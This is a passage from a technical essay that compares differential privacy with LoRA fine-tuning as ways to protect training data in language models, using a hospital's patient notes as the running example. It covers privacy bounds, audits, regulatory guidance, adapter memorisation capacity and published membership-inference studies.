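The inequality converts epsilon into a limit on attack success. With an epsilon of 1, a delta of 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%. An attacker can therefore expect to identify at most about 27 of 1,000 training records, compared with ten by blind guessing.

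The bound grows quickly because epsilon is in the exponent. At an epsilon of 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the formula gives a rate of nearly 3,000%, which is useless. The DP condition also applies to the "out" answers, with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, which gives a second limit:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

For an epsilon of 8, this is 99.97%. A procedure could satisfy the guarantee and still let an attacker identify nearly every training record.

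Few real procedures are that bad. The general bound has to cover every procedure with the stated epsilon and delta, and for a particular one we can often calculate more. The simplest example is a single Gaussian mechanism, which computes one answer from the data and adds Gaussian noise to it once. At worst, the attacker sees a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 if the record is absent and mean $\mu$ if it is present, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Here $\mu$ is the sensitivity of the answer divided by the standard deviation of the noise. To keep false positives at 1%, the attacker must answer "in" only when the number exceeds 2.326. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

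$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(\mu - 2.326)$$

The value of $\mu$ that belongs to a given epsilon and delta is the solution of

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)$$

For an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, $\mu$ is about 1.67, so the true positive rate at 1% false positives is at most $\Phi(-0.66)$, or about 25%. The table gives this limit for four values of epsilon, at the same delta and false positive rate.

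| Epsilon | Highest TPR, any procedure | $\mu$ | Highest TPR, single Gaussian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.50 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.93 | 8.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 25% |

The two columns are close at an epsilon of 1 but very far apart at 8, so a patient learns little from a large epsilon alone. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* recommends reporting $\mu$ instead for many machine-learning mechanisms, because it determines the whole trade-off between true and false positives. DP-SGD adds noise thousands of times to randomly chosen batches, so the last column may not apply to it, and the developer has to calculate the trade-off curve for the actual training run.

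Weak guarantees also complicate the case for differential privacy. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) calls the theoretical guarantees at an epsilon of 7 or more "essentially vacuous", yet models trained that way can withstand the best known membership attacks. The paper suggests that practical attackers lack exact knowledge of nearly all the private data, and that real datasets may be easier to defend than the worst case. That may well be right, but a developer who relies on it is trusting that known attacks will fail, just as LoRA's supporters do.

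An epsilon too large to hide membership can still give a useful bound on the extraction of a long secret. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would write the patient's four-digit code on one attempt in 10,000. If the code occurs in no other record, training on this one can raise that chance to at most about 0.03% at an epsilon of 1, 0.55% at 4 and 30% at 8. For a nine-digit number with a baseline chance of one in a billion, the limit at an epsilon of 8 is about 0.0013%, most of which comes from delta. Such limits may partly explain why Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found weak DP sufficient against the extraction attacks they ran.

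### Why a failed attack is no substitute

A privacy audit uses the same inequality in reverse. Instead of starting with epsilon and limiting the attack, the auditor starts with a successful attack and works out how large epsilon must be:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a hospital trains a model 1,000 times with one patient's note and 1,000 times without it. An attack flags 30 of the models trained with the note and 10 of those trained without it as having used the note, so its true positive rate is 3% and its false positive rate is 1%. With a delta of 0.00001, epsilon is at least $\ln(0.02999/0.01)$, or about 1.1.

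The result is only a lower bound on epsilon, whereas DP guarantees an upper bound, as *Ted is writing things* explains. If a better attack recognised 400 of the models trained on the note with the same ten false alarms, the lower bound would rise to 3.7, even though the training had not changed. If the hospital had used LoRA without added noise, the true epsilon would be infinite, as Hu and colleagues proved, but an audit could still return 1.1, or even 0.

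Even the lower bound is uncertain, because 30 and 10 are small counts and chance could explain much of the gap between them. After allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, the hospital can conclude only that epsilon is at least about 0.1. To raise this bound to 1.0, it would need about 100,000 models of each kind, with the same rates. An audit may therefore report a reassuringly low epsilon just because the auditor ran too few trials.

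Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Epsilon*, propose a metric calculated from an attack's true and false positive rates. It needs only a model's predictions, so a developer can apply it without retraining the model, even if it was trained without DP. They call what it measures "empirical privacy", a term that is easy to confuse with DP's formal guarantee. The metric could be useful for comparing two LoRA models, but a developer who quoted it to patients as the epsilon of a DP guarantee would be presenting a lower bound on privacy loss as an upper bound.

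*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that evaluators often use attacks they haven't adapted to the defence under test, a known mistake in other areas of machine-learning security. They also tend to compare the defence with a version of DP-SGD that is less accurate than the best available, which makes the defence's trade-off between privacy and accuracy look better than it is. To correct the first mistake, the researchers designed a new attack for each of five defences and aimed it at planted records that imitate the most vulnerable real ones. A LoRA study that runs one standard attack on randomly chosen records neither adapts the attack to LoRA nor targets the most vulnerable records.

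Audits are still useful when there is a proof, because the proof applies to the algorithm on paper and the program may contain a mistake, such as adding noise to the wrong quantity. If the hospital had claimed an epsilon of 1 and a sufficiently large audit then showed that epsilon was at least 1.1, it would know that the program or the proof contained a mistake.

### Training on the same data again

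Hospitals rarely train a model only once. Suppose this one tunes a new model on the same notes every quarter, each time with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001. Under simple composition, the epsilons and deltas add up, so after a year the four models together have an epsilon of at most 4 and a delta of at most 0.00004. If an attacker can study all four, the highest true positive rate the guarantee allows at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to 55%.

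More careful accounting can give a much better total. For Gaussian mechanisms, the values of $\mu$ combine as

$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots}$$

If each release were a single Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 1, four releases together would have a $\mu$ of about 0.54, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 2.2 at the original delta. The highest true positive rate would be 3.7%. Either way, the hospital can decide in January how much privacy loss it will accept that year and stop when it reaches the limit. It could divide this privacy budget between different kinds of release, such as a language model and published statistics.

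Leakage measured on separate releases can't be added up like this, because two releases that are harmless separately can be revealing together. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five on one team earn €480,000 in total. Neither document gives anyone's salary, but anyone who reads both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

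Something similar could happen with LoRA. A hospital might release an adapter in March and another in April, after one patient has withdrawn her notes. An attack on each adapter alone might find nothing, but comparing the two might reveal that she had been a patient. To rule this out by testing, the hospital would have to attack the adapters in combination. Four releases have 15 possible combinations and twelve have 4,095, and testing them all would still not give an upper bound on the leakage from any of them. With DP, adding up the privacy-loss bounds for each release gives a bound for the whole series.

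### What official bodies ask for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its advice on judging DP claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls of putting the mathematics into practice. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. DP cannot support that promise, because even a small epsilon only limits how much an attacker's chances improve. A buyer should at least ask for epsilon, delta and the unit of data that the guarantee covers.

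*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that epsilon varies more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. A system labelled "differentially private" may therefore offer strong protection or almost none.

European regulators instead start by asking whether a model is anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to one that is. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told the Irish data protection authority that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, must be "insignificant" for any person in the training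 data, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

The words "any person" support the case for a formal guarantee, because a low average rate of extraction doesn't meet the test if a few patients remain exposed. The EDPB also says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only, which is the same limit that auditors face. It wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, so a hospital that publishes an adapter can't rely on a filter in its chatbot.

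But the EDPB doesn't require DP. It lists DP as an example of a privacy-preserving technique that authorities should look for, alongside the choice of data, methods to reduce overfitting, and testing. Having or lacking any one of these isn't decisive. The board also accepts that a model only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. A hospital might therefore be able to argue that LoRA, with duplicates removed and thorough tests, is enough for an internal tool, but the argument would have to hold for every patient.

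The later guidelines on anonymisation are stricter and clearer on this point. The EDPB adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, and consultation ran until 30 October, so the wording may change. Under the draft, a dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, although some people may have better protection than others. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, but it has to give the attacker enough confidence to act on the result. In one EDPB example, an attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but can't tell which of many inferences is right, and the EDPB doesn't treat this as a breach. Measuring true positives at a low false positive rate follows the same reasoning.

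The draft also contains a test that closely resembles the definition of DP. To find out whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data, the EDPB suggests producing the output once from the original dataset and once from a copy without him. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from facts about the population, not from his data. DP makes the same comparison and sets a numerical limit on the difference. However, the EDPB's test removes *all* of John Smith's data, whereas ordinary DP-SGD considers the removal of one record.

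### Whose secret does the guarantee cover?

The most practical objection to DP for language models comes from that gap. OpenDP's *The Local Model* illustrates the gap with a dataset of taxi trips. A guarantee for each trip hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips someone took. A guarantee for each person hides whether they took a taxi at all. A guarantee for each user account falls between the two, since one person may open several accounts.

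In a hospital, the difference can be large. For a person with $k$ records, a record-level guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ weakens to

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

A guarantee with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001 for each record weakens to an epsilon of 4 and a delta of about 0.0008 for a patient with four records, which is close to the average in the medical collection that Bossy and colleagues used. The highest true positive rate an attack could then reach at 1% false positives is about 55%. Patients with ten records are often the sickest and have the most to hide, and for them delta alone is about 0.8, which makes the guarantee practically worthless.

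A guarantee also weakens as data is collected repeatedly over time. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists an epsilon of 16 per person per day for a feature that Apple uses to study which websites' videos people mute. The blog converted this figure from Apple's documented guarantee, which applies to each collection of data. Under simple composition, the total epsilon for one person over a week would be 112.

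User-level DP is the usual way to protect people who contribute several records. It treats all of a person's records as one unit, so two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in whether they include that person's records. In user-level DP-SGD, the developer samples patients instead of notes and clips the combined gradient from each patient's notes. A patient with forty notes can then move the weights no further than a patient with one. The developer must know which records belong to the same person, which is easy with patient numbers but hard with anonymous web pages.

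User-level protection needs more noise than record-level protection for the same epsilon. A batch of 60 is about 5% of that collection's 1,304 records but 20% of its 296 patients, and the required noise grows with that share. Lost accuracy and extra computation therefore matter even more with user-level protection, and anyone comparing LoRA with DP needs to know whether the DP figures refer to records or users.

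Grouping records by patient doesn't settle what counts as one person's secret. A woman's note may record that her mother had breast cancer, and a message between two friends may be about a third person. *How to DP-fy ML* summarises the argument of Brown and colleagues (2022) that neither DP nor removing sensitive text fully reflects the privacy expectations of the people behind the data. An appropriate unit is hard to choose for text, the line between public and private data is blurred, and the context in which someone reveals a fact matters. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the nurse to know and her employer not to. DP limits how much her record affects the model, but it can't represent who may know about the miscarriage.

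Bossy and colleagues use this problem to defend measuring memorisation alongside DP. They cite Brown and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues (2024) for the view that it is unclear where DP should draw the boundaries of a secret in natural language. They also cite Lukas and colleagues (2023), who extracted personal details from language models trained with DP.

Such an extraction needn't contradict the guarantee. If a telephone number occurs in ten records, a record-level epsilon of 1 allows those records together to multiply its chance of appearing by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, ignoring delta. An epsilon of 10 allows the same increase from a single record. The number may also have been in the pre-training data, which DP fine-tuning doesn't protect. The finding is a good reason to distrust claims that a model was "trained with DP" if they don't state the epsilon and the unit of protection.

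These objections weaken the claim that a proved epsilon is all a patient needs. But they give little support to LoRA as the alternative, because measuring leakage also requires deciding where private information begins and ends. Das and colleagues had to ask GPT-4 which tokens were sensitive before they could measure how well LoRA protected them, and a researcher who plants canaries has to decide what a secret looks like and how often it occurs. With DP, the developer states the unit of protection openly and can enlarge it, for instance by treating a family's notes as one record. If half the hospital's notes mention a fact, no workable unit is large enough to protect it, and the only safe course is to remove it from the data before training.

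## Does LoRA leak less when it learns as much?

A model that has learned nothing from its training data can't reveal any of it. As training goes on, a model fits the data more closely and generally leaks more, whichever weights the training changes. So if a LoRA model leaks less than a fully fine-tuned one, that may simply be because it has learned less. Hu, Düngler and colleagues similarly remark that a low rank weakens attacks by lowering the model's accuracy. If learning less were the whole explanation, a hospital could get the same privacy by stopping full fine-tuning early, and a LoRA model trained to perform as well as a fully fine-tuned one would leak just as much.

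Bossy and colleagues also tried to tune Llama 3.1 8B, but no learning rate in their search made it better at medical questions. At some rates its accuracy dropped sharply and it memorised a lot, while at lower rates its accuracy stayed the same and it memorised nothing. They left the model out of their comparisons. Someone who had kept only the low-rate runs could have reported that tuning was perfectly private, even though the model had learned nothing useful.

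A fair comparison therefore has to separately tune each method's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It also has to compare models that have learned equally much, as measured by a task score or by validation loss, the model's error on similar text outside the training data. Error on the training data is not a suitable measure because memorising the records lowers it too.

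### LoRA needs a higher learning rate

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines (2025) tuned 14 Llama and Qwen models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in very short runs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a wider gap, roughly 33-fold, on four datasets from commercial customers. Across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, LoRA did best at about 0.001 and full fine-tuning at about 0.00003.

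LoRA's starting values partly explain this, because $B$ starts at zero and the effective learning rate rises only as $B$ grows. But Thinking Machines say they have no adequate theory of why the best ratio is about ten. Rank may also matter. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, whereas *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes a best rate that shifts whenever the adapter's size changes.

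According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate by mistake. This produces a disappointing model in ordinary work, and in a privacy experiment it would make LoRA look safer than it is.

With a suitable learning rate, LoRA can learn nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the two performed equally well on small and medium datasets when LoRA adapted all the layers and the adapter had enough weights to hold the information in the data. O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. Neither team measured leakage, but their results show that researchers can train models with LoRA and full fine-tuning to almost the same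 level before comparing what they leak.

### The leakage studies under this test

Wang and Li trained every method at a learning rate of 0.0002 for ten passes through the data. That rate is about seven times the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full fine-tuning, and a fifth of the best rate they found for LoRA. Their figures come from newer models and may not apply to GPT-2. If they do, both errors probably widened the gap in LoRA's favour. The ten passes may have widened it further, since O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after about two.

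Wang and Li also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. Most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learned less than feed-forward-only LoRA, even when both trained about a quarter of a billion weights. Wang and Li may therefore have found near-zero copying partly because their version of LoRA learns poorly.

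One of their results does favour LoRA. They trained GPT-2 small with six combinations of rank, scaling and dropout, and the ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.592. The highest-scoring combination's closest copy of a training text had a similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for a combination that scored 0.585. So a LoRA model that did better at the task didn't necessarily copy more. But the range of scores is very narrow, and none of the six LoRA models matched a fully tuned one on validation loss.

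Bossy and colleagues' experiments are a much better test. For each model and method, they tried four learning rates, up to 0.001 for LoRA and 0.0005 for full fine-tuning, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also adapted all the projection matrices, not just those in the attention layers.

In the Goldfish experiment, the two baseline versions of Llama 3.2 3B learned about equally much, with LoRA slightly ahead on accuracy. The LoRA version reproduced 29% of the repeated passages nearly verbatim, compared with 62% for the fully tuned version. Weaker learning can't easily explain this difference.

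The team's experiment with different ranks is less favourable to LoRA. LoRA's large reductions in leakage all came with lower accuracy, and the first rank to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning, 256, leaked almost as much as full fine-tuning did. The team's results therefore support opposite answers for the same base model and data, depending on LoRA's rank, scaling and learning rate.

Accuracy on medical questions is also a loose way to match the models, because the leaked passages come from patients' notes. Matching the models' loss on notes outside the training data would be a stricter test.

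### Why low rank might still help

Bossy and colleagues suggest that LoRA may reduce "benign overfitting", or fitting peculiarities of the training records without helping or hurting performance on new data. Rare details may need directions in the weights that a low-rank update leaves out, as Das and colleagues also suggested. Bossy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that full fine-tuning makes changes whose rank is 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA updates, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

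If this is right, other ways of discouraging overfitting should help full fine-tuning too, as Bossy and colleagues expect. In their experiments, full fine-tuning with the Goldfish loss leaked less than LoRA on its own, although it lost some accuracy. Comparing LoRA with plain full fine-tuning may therefore exaggerate its benefit to a developer willing to use such methods.

Research on forgetting gives some indirect evidence about the low-rank structure. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models kept their earlier abilities while learning programming or mathematics. After tuning on programming instructions, rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509 on those abilities and full fine-tuning scored 0.414. In mathematics, rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 0.567 against 0.559. LoRA had also learned less of the new material,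 so this result, like many leakage comparisons, does not compare the methods at equal levels of learning.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) removed that weakness by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, which suggests that the low-rank structure itself limits how far tuning disturbs the model, though at high learning rates LoRA sometimes forgot more than full fine-tuning. These results measure the forgetting of old abilities rather than the leakage of new records, so they only make it more plausible that the structure also affects leakage.

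### The conflict over the output layer

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues compared leakage at equal learning in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), several years before the LoRA studies did. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and company emails for 20 passes at three learning rates, and measured leakage and validation perplexity after each pass. Perplexity is another form of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 24 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely ones.

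The study tested a method related to LoRA, not LoRA itself. This method inserts small "bottleneck" networks into a frozen model and trains only those. The study measured leakage with a membership inference attack that compares the tuned model's probability for a text with the original GPT-2's, allowing a false positive rate of up to 10%. The table shows Wikipedia results chosen to have similar perplexities.

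| Part of GPT-2 trained | Weights trained | Validation perplexity | Training records identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 124.4 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| Output layer | 38.6 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| One of the 12 transformer blocks | 7.1 million | 23.35–24.39 | 20.8–22.6% |
| Large bottleneck networks | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Small bottleneck networks | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

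Training fewer weights did not reliably reduce leakage. The output layer has less than a third of the model's weights, but tuning it alone leaked by far the most. The large bottleneck networks leaked somewhat less than a single transformer block with the same number of weights. The methods ranked differently when measured by the exposure of a planted six-digit secret. On the newspaper text, its exposure was 4.5 with the small networks, 7.0 with full fine-tuning and 12.4 with the large networks, at almost the same perplexity.

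Mireshghallah and colleagues also found a long stretch of training in which perplexity hardly changed but the attack identified more and more records. Two models with the same validation loss can therefore leak very different amounts if one has trained for longer. A fair comparison should measure leakage and loss for each method throughout training rather than at one point where the losses match.

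Wang and Li found almost no copying after what they call "head-only" tuning. They argue that membership inference misses much of what a model memorises, so the earlier study may have underestimated leakage. Underestimation might explain the study's low figures for full fine-tuning, but it can't explain why the study's attack identified 81.6% of records after the output layer was tuned.

The two studies measured different things. On the newspaper text, tuning the output layer gave the planted secret an exposure of 12.0, which corresponds to a rank of about 244 among the million possible six-digit numbers. Wang and Li looked for copying in freely generated texts, a test that would probably miss memorisation this weak.

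The two studies also trained different layers. Mireshghallah and colleagues trained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. Wang and Li trained that layer and the last two transformer blocks. The extra blocks may let the model adapt to the new text without relying on the output layer alone. When the earlier study tuned just the last block, the attack identified only 21.3% of the training records. Finding out how much each difference matters would require applying both measures to both versions.

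### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines say that LoRA learns well only if the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the dataset. An adapter with that much capacity may also be able to store individual records, which would be a privacy risk.

We can roughly estimate how much a LoRA adapter could store from the number of weights it trains. GPT-2 small has 12 query matrices, one in each attention layer. Rank-16 LoRA on these trains 12 × 24,576 = 294,912 weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 1.06 million bits, or roughly 130 kilobytes. Thinking Machines mention a lower estimate of 2 bits per weight, by Allen-Zhu and Li, which would give 74 kilobytes.

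Even the lower estimate, 74 kilobytes, is enough to store many short records. At a perplexity of 24, an average token takes about 4.6 bits to store, so 74 kilobytes could hold about 640 notes of 200 tokens each. The higher estimate, 130 kilobytes, could hold about 230,000 tokens, or more than 1,100 such notes. Alternatively, it could hold some 35,000 random nine-digit numbers at about 30 bits each, not counting the information needed to link each number to a person.

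These figures are very uncertain because Morris and colleagues measured models trained from scratch, and an adapter on a frozen model may store more or less per weight. The adapter also has to use some of its capacity for the task. If a hospital has a million notes, an adapter that can store 1,100 of them can't memorise most of the dataset. But that limit doesn't protect any particular patient, because that patient's note could be among the 1,100.

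Some researchers deliberately use LoRA adapters to store new facts, and have tested how much they can hold. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught two models, each with eight billion weights, made-up names and telephone numbers and, separately, false facts that contradicted what the models had learned in pre-training. They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of data from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Recall improved with rank, but with diminishing returns. At any fixed rank, recall dropped sharply once the data exceeded a certain amount.

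Back and colleagues found that adapters stored the most per trained weight at around rank 4, so halving the rank doesn't necessarily halve how much an adapter can store. They also found that adapters on the feed-forward layers stored more than adapters on the attention layers. This is another reason to expect little copying from the attention-only LoRA that Wang and Li used.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, give more exact figures for telephone numbers. They put an adapter on the feed-forward part of a single layer and averaged the results over lists of different lengths. With ordinary training, the share of numbers that the model reproduced exactly was:

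| Rank | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 37.8% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 59.3% | 100% |

The longest lists had about 8,000 entries for Llama and 3,200 for Qwen, because the researchers measured length in tokens and Llama uses fewer tokens per number. Llama's lower scores therefore don't mean it has a worse memory.

In a harder test, Xu and colleagues trained adapters to reproduce a single text of random tokens, from 50 to 10,000 tokens long. There is no grammar or meaning to help with such a text, so the model has to store it token by token. They found that the loss fell by

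$$\Delta L = C\,r^{a}\,\ell^{-b} + c$$

where $r$ is the rank, $\ell$ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted to each model and type of data. Both exponents are positive, so a higher rank helps and a longer text makes the task harder.

However, a low average loss did not ensure exact recall. A model that always picks the most likely token is certain to pick the correct one if that token's probability is above 50%. Below that, it may pick another token, and one wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong. In one set of tests, 28% of all first errors occurred at a single position in the text. An extraction test that stops at the first mistake may therefore miss a passage that the adapter has mostly stored. An attacker who could supply the missing token might recover much of the rest.

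Xu and colleagues then focused training on the tokens that the model hadn't yet learned reliably. With this method, Llama reproduced random texts of every tested length perfectly at rank 16, and Qwen did so at rank 128. With ordinary training at those ranks, Llama got 94.7% of the tokens right and Qwen got 40.0%. The Llama adapter covered one matrix in each of two layers and had 589,824 weights. A text of 10,000 random tokens contains at most about 170,000 bits, or 0.3 bits per weight, so the experiment does not contradict the higher capacity estimates.

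These results show that a rank-16 adapter can store a long text word for word, but not that this usually happens. The researchers trained the adapters to memorise, and in some of the telephone-number experiments they used hundreds of passes through the data. A hospital would normally stop after a few.

Learning a task may need less capacity than memorising records. When O'Neill and colleagues raised the rank from 16 to 64, validation loss fell by only 0.003 to 0.006 nats, which makes the right token at most about 0.6% more probable on average. Over the same range of ranks, Bossy and colleagues saw verbatim reproduction of repeated records rise from 0.3% to 21%. The two studies used different data, and Bossy and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the rank, so the figures don't establish how much a lower rank improves privacy when the model learns the task equally well. A hospital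 could find out for its own data by tuning the learning rate at each rank, then comparing the ranks on both loss on unseen notes and extraction rate on the training notes.

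## What stronger attacks find in LoRA models

The lowest leakage figures for LoRA come from fairly simple attacks. Wang and Li let models write freely and looked for copied text, while Bossy and colleagues prompted models with part of a record. An attacker with more information, or a better way of using it, might detect training records that those tests missed.

Much depends on what the developer releases. The table lists attackers roughly from weakest to strongest.

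| What the attacker has | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Text that the model writes | A chatbot user, or someone who receives synthetic data |
| The probability of each token | A customer of a service that reports it |
| The public base model as well | The same customer, on learning which model the developer tuned |
| The adapter file | Anyone who downloads a published adapter |
| Data very like the training data | Another hospital, or a rival firm |
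| The power to plant records | A contributor to the data, or the developer running a test |

A hospital that publishes an adapter gives everyone the first four kinds of access. The adapter only works with its base model, which its description usually names (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025, *LoRA-Leak*). The services OpenAI and Hugging Face offered at the time revealed much less. They did not report the model's loss on a customer's own text, which most membership attacks need.

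### An attacker who sees only text

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested how much an attacker can learn from only the text a model generates. They used rank-64 LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The training data included 3,000 canaries, each repeated ten times. They held out another 3,000 canaries of the same kind for comparison.

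The tuned model then wrote 100,000 emails. The researchers tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on these emails, rather than searching them for copied passages, and measured how much more probable each canary had become in that copy. A canary may change the wording of many emails very slightly, and training on all of them adds these changes together.

At a 1% false positive rate, this attack identified 32.7% of the most detectable kind of canary and 12.3% of canaries that were ordinary Enron emails. An older attack that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens identified about 1.5% of either kind from the same text, barely more than the 1% expected by chance. A search for copied text can therefore miss a leak that a better attack would find in the same output.

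The new attack depended heavily on repetition. When canaries appeared three times instead of ten, it found less than 3% of them. A patient whose details appear only once is probably much safer from this attacker.

### Separating what the model learned from what was easy

An attacker who can see token probabilities can calculate the model's loss on a record, but a low loss does not prove that the record was in the training data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *SOFT* that a common sentence from outside the training data may have a lower loss than an unusual sentence from inside it. A standard appointment letter, for example, is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

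The base model helps to solve this problem because it shows how easy the text was before fine-tuning. The attacker calculates

$$s(x) = L_{\text{base}}(x) - L_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token on record $x$. Suppose the appointment letter's loss falls from 1.50 to 1.45, while that of an unusual clinical note falls from 3.40 to 3.00. Judged by the tuned model's loss alone, the letter looks more like a training record. But its loss fell by only 0.05 and the note's fell by 0.40, so the note is the likelier member. Outside records become somewhat easier too, as the model learns how clinical notes generally read, so the attacker looks for unusually large falls.

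Ran and colleagues tested this idea with fifteen attacks on LoRA models. Different attacks use the loss, the least likely tokens, rephrased records, noise added to the weights, or gradients. Six use the base model as a reference, and five of those were new. The researchers tuned three models on news classification, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 training records per task. They deliberately chose cautious settings, rank 4 and three passes through the data, which avoided heavy overfitting. The table gives the AUC of the best attack without the base model, then with it.

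| Model | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.581 → 0.603 | 0.540 → 0.546 | 0.569 → 0.592 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.682 → 0.721 | 0.599 → 0.643 | 0.633 → 0.686 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

Using the base model as a reference improved the best attack result in all nine cases, by 0.006 to 0.086. Some individual attacks improved much more. On Llama's conversations, an attack that compares a record with rephrased versions of itself rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.646. In a few cases the reference made an attack worse, most often one that measures gradients.

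In six of the nine cases, the best attack needed only token probabilities from the two models. In the other three, it added noise to the weights, which requires the adapter file. Withholding the file while still reporting token probabilities would therefore have stopped only the three attacks that needed it.

### Training choices and simple defences

How much LoRA leaks can vary widely with the settings. After ten training passes instead of three, the best attack's AUC approached 1.0, especially for Llama 2. The choice of layers also mattered, even when Ran and colleagues kept the number of trained weights roughly equal. On the news data, the best AUC for Llama was 0.765 with LoRA on all the main matrices and about 0.60 with LoRA on the attention layers only, as in Wang and Li's setup. Most of the extra leakage came from the "up" and "gate" matrices in each feed-forward layer.

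Leaving out those two matrices was one of four defences the researchers tried on Llama 2. It lowered the AUC on the medical questions from 0.775 to 0.654, but the model also did somewhat worse at that task. Dropout offered a better trade-off. At a rate of 95%, far above the usual 5% or so, it cut the AUC on the news data from 0.764 to 0.610 without raising validation loss. On the medical questions it cut the AUC from 0.779 to 0.691, while validation loss rose only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.959. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made no real difference.

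Differential privacy reduced every attack to near chance (the highest AUC was 0.539), but it raised validation loss and made training 7 to 31 times slower, so Ran and colleagues call it impractical. The results for dropout are promising, but they did not adapt their attacks to it.

Ran and colleagues report only the AUC, not the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Each test used 512 records from outside the training set, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would depend on about five of them.

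### Looking where the model is wrong

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) used 10,000 training records and 10,000 records from outside the training set per test, enough to measure low false positive rates. The attack, EZ-MIA, also compares the tuned model with its base, but only where the tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong.

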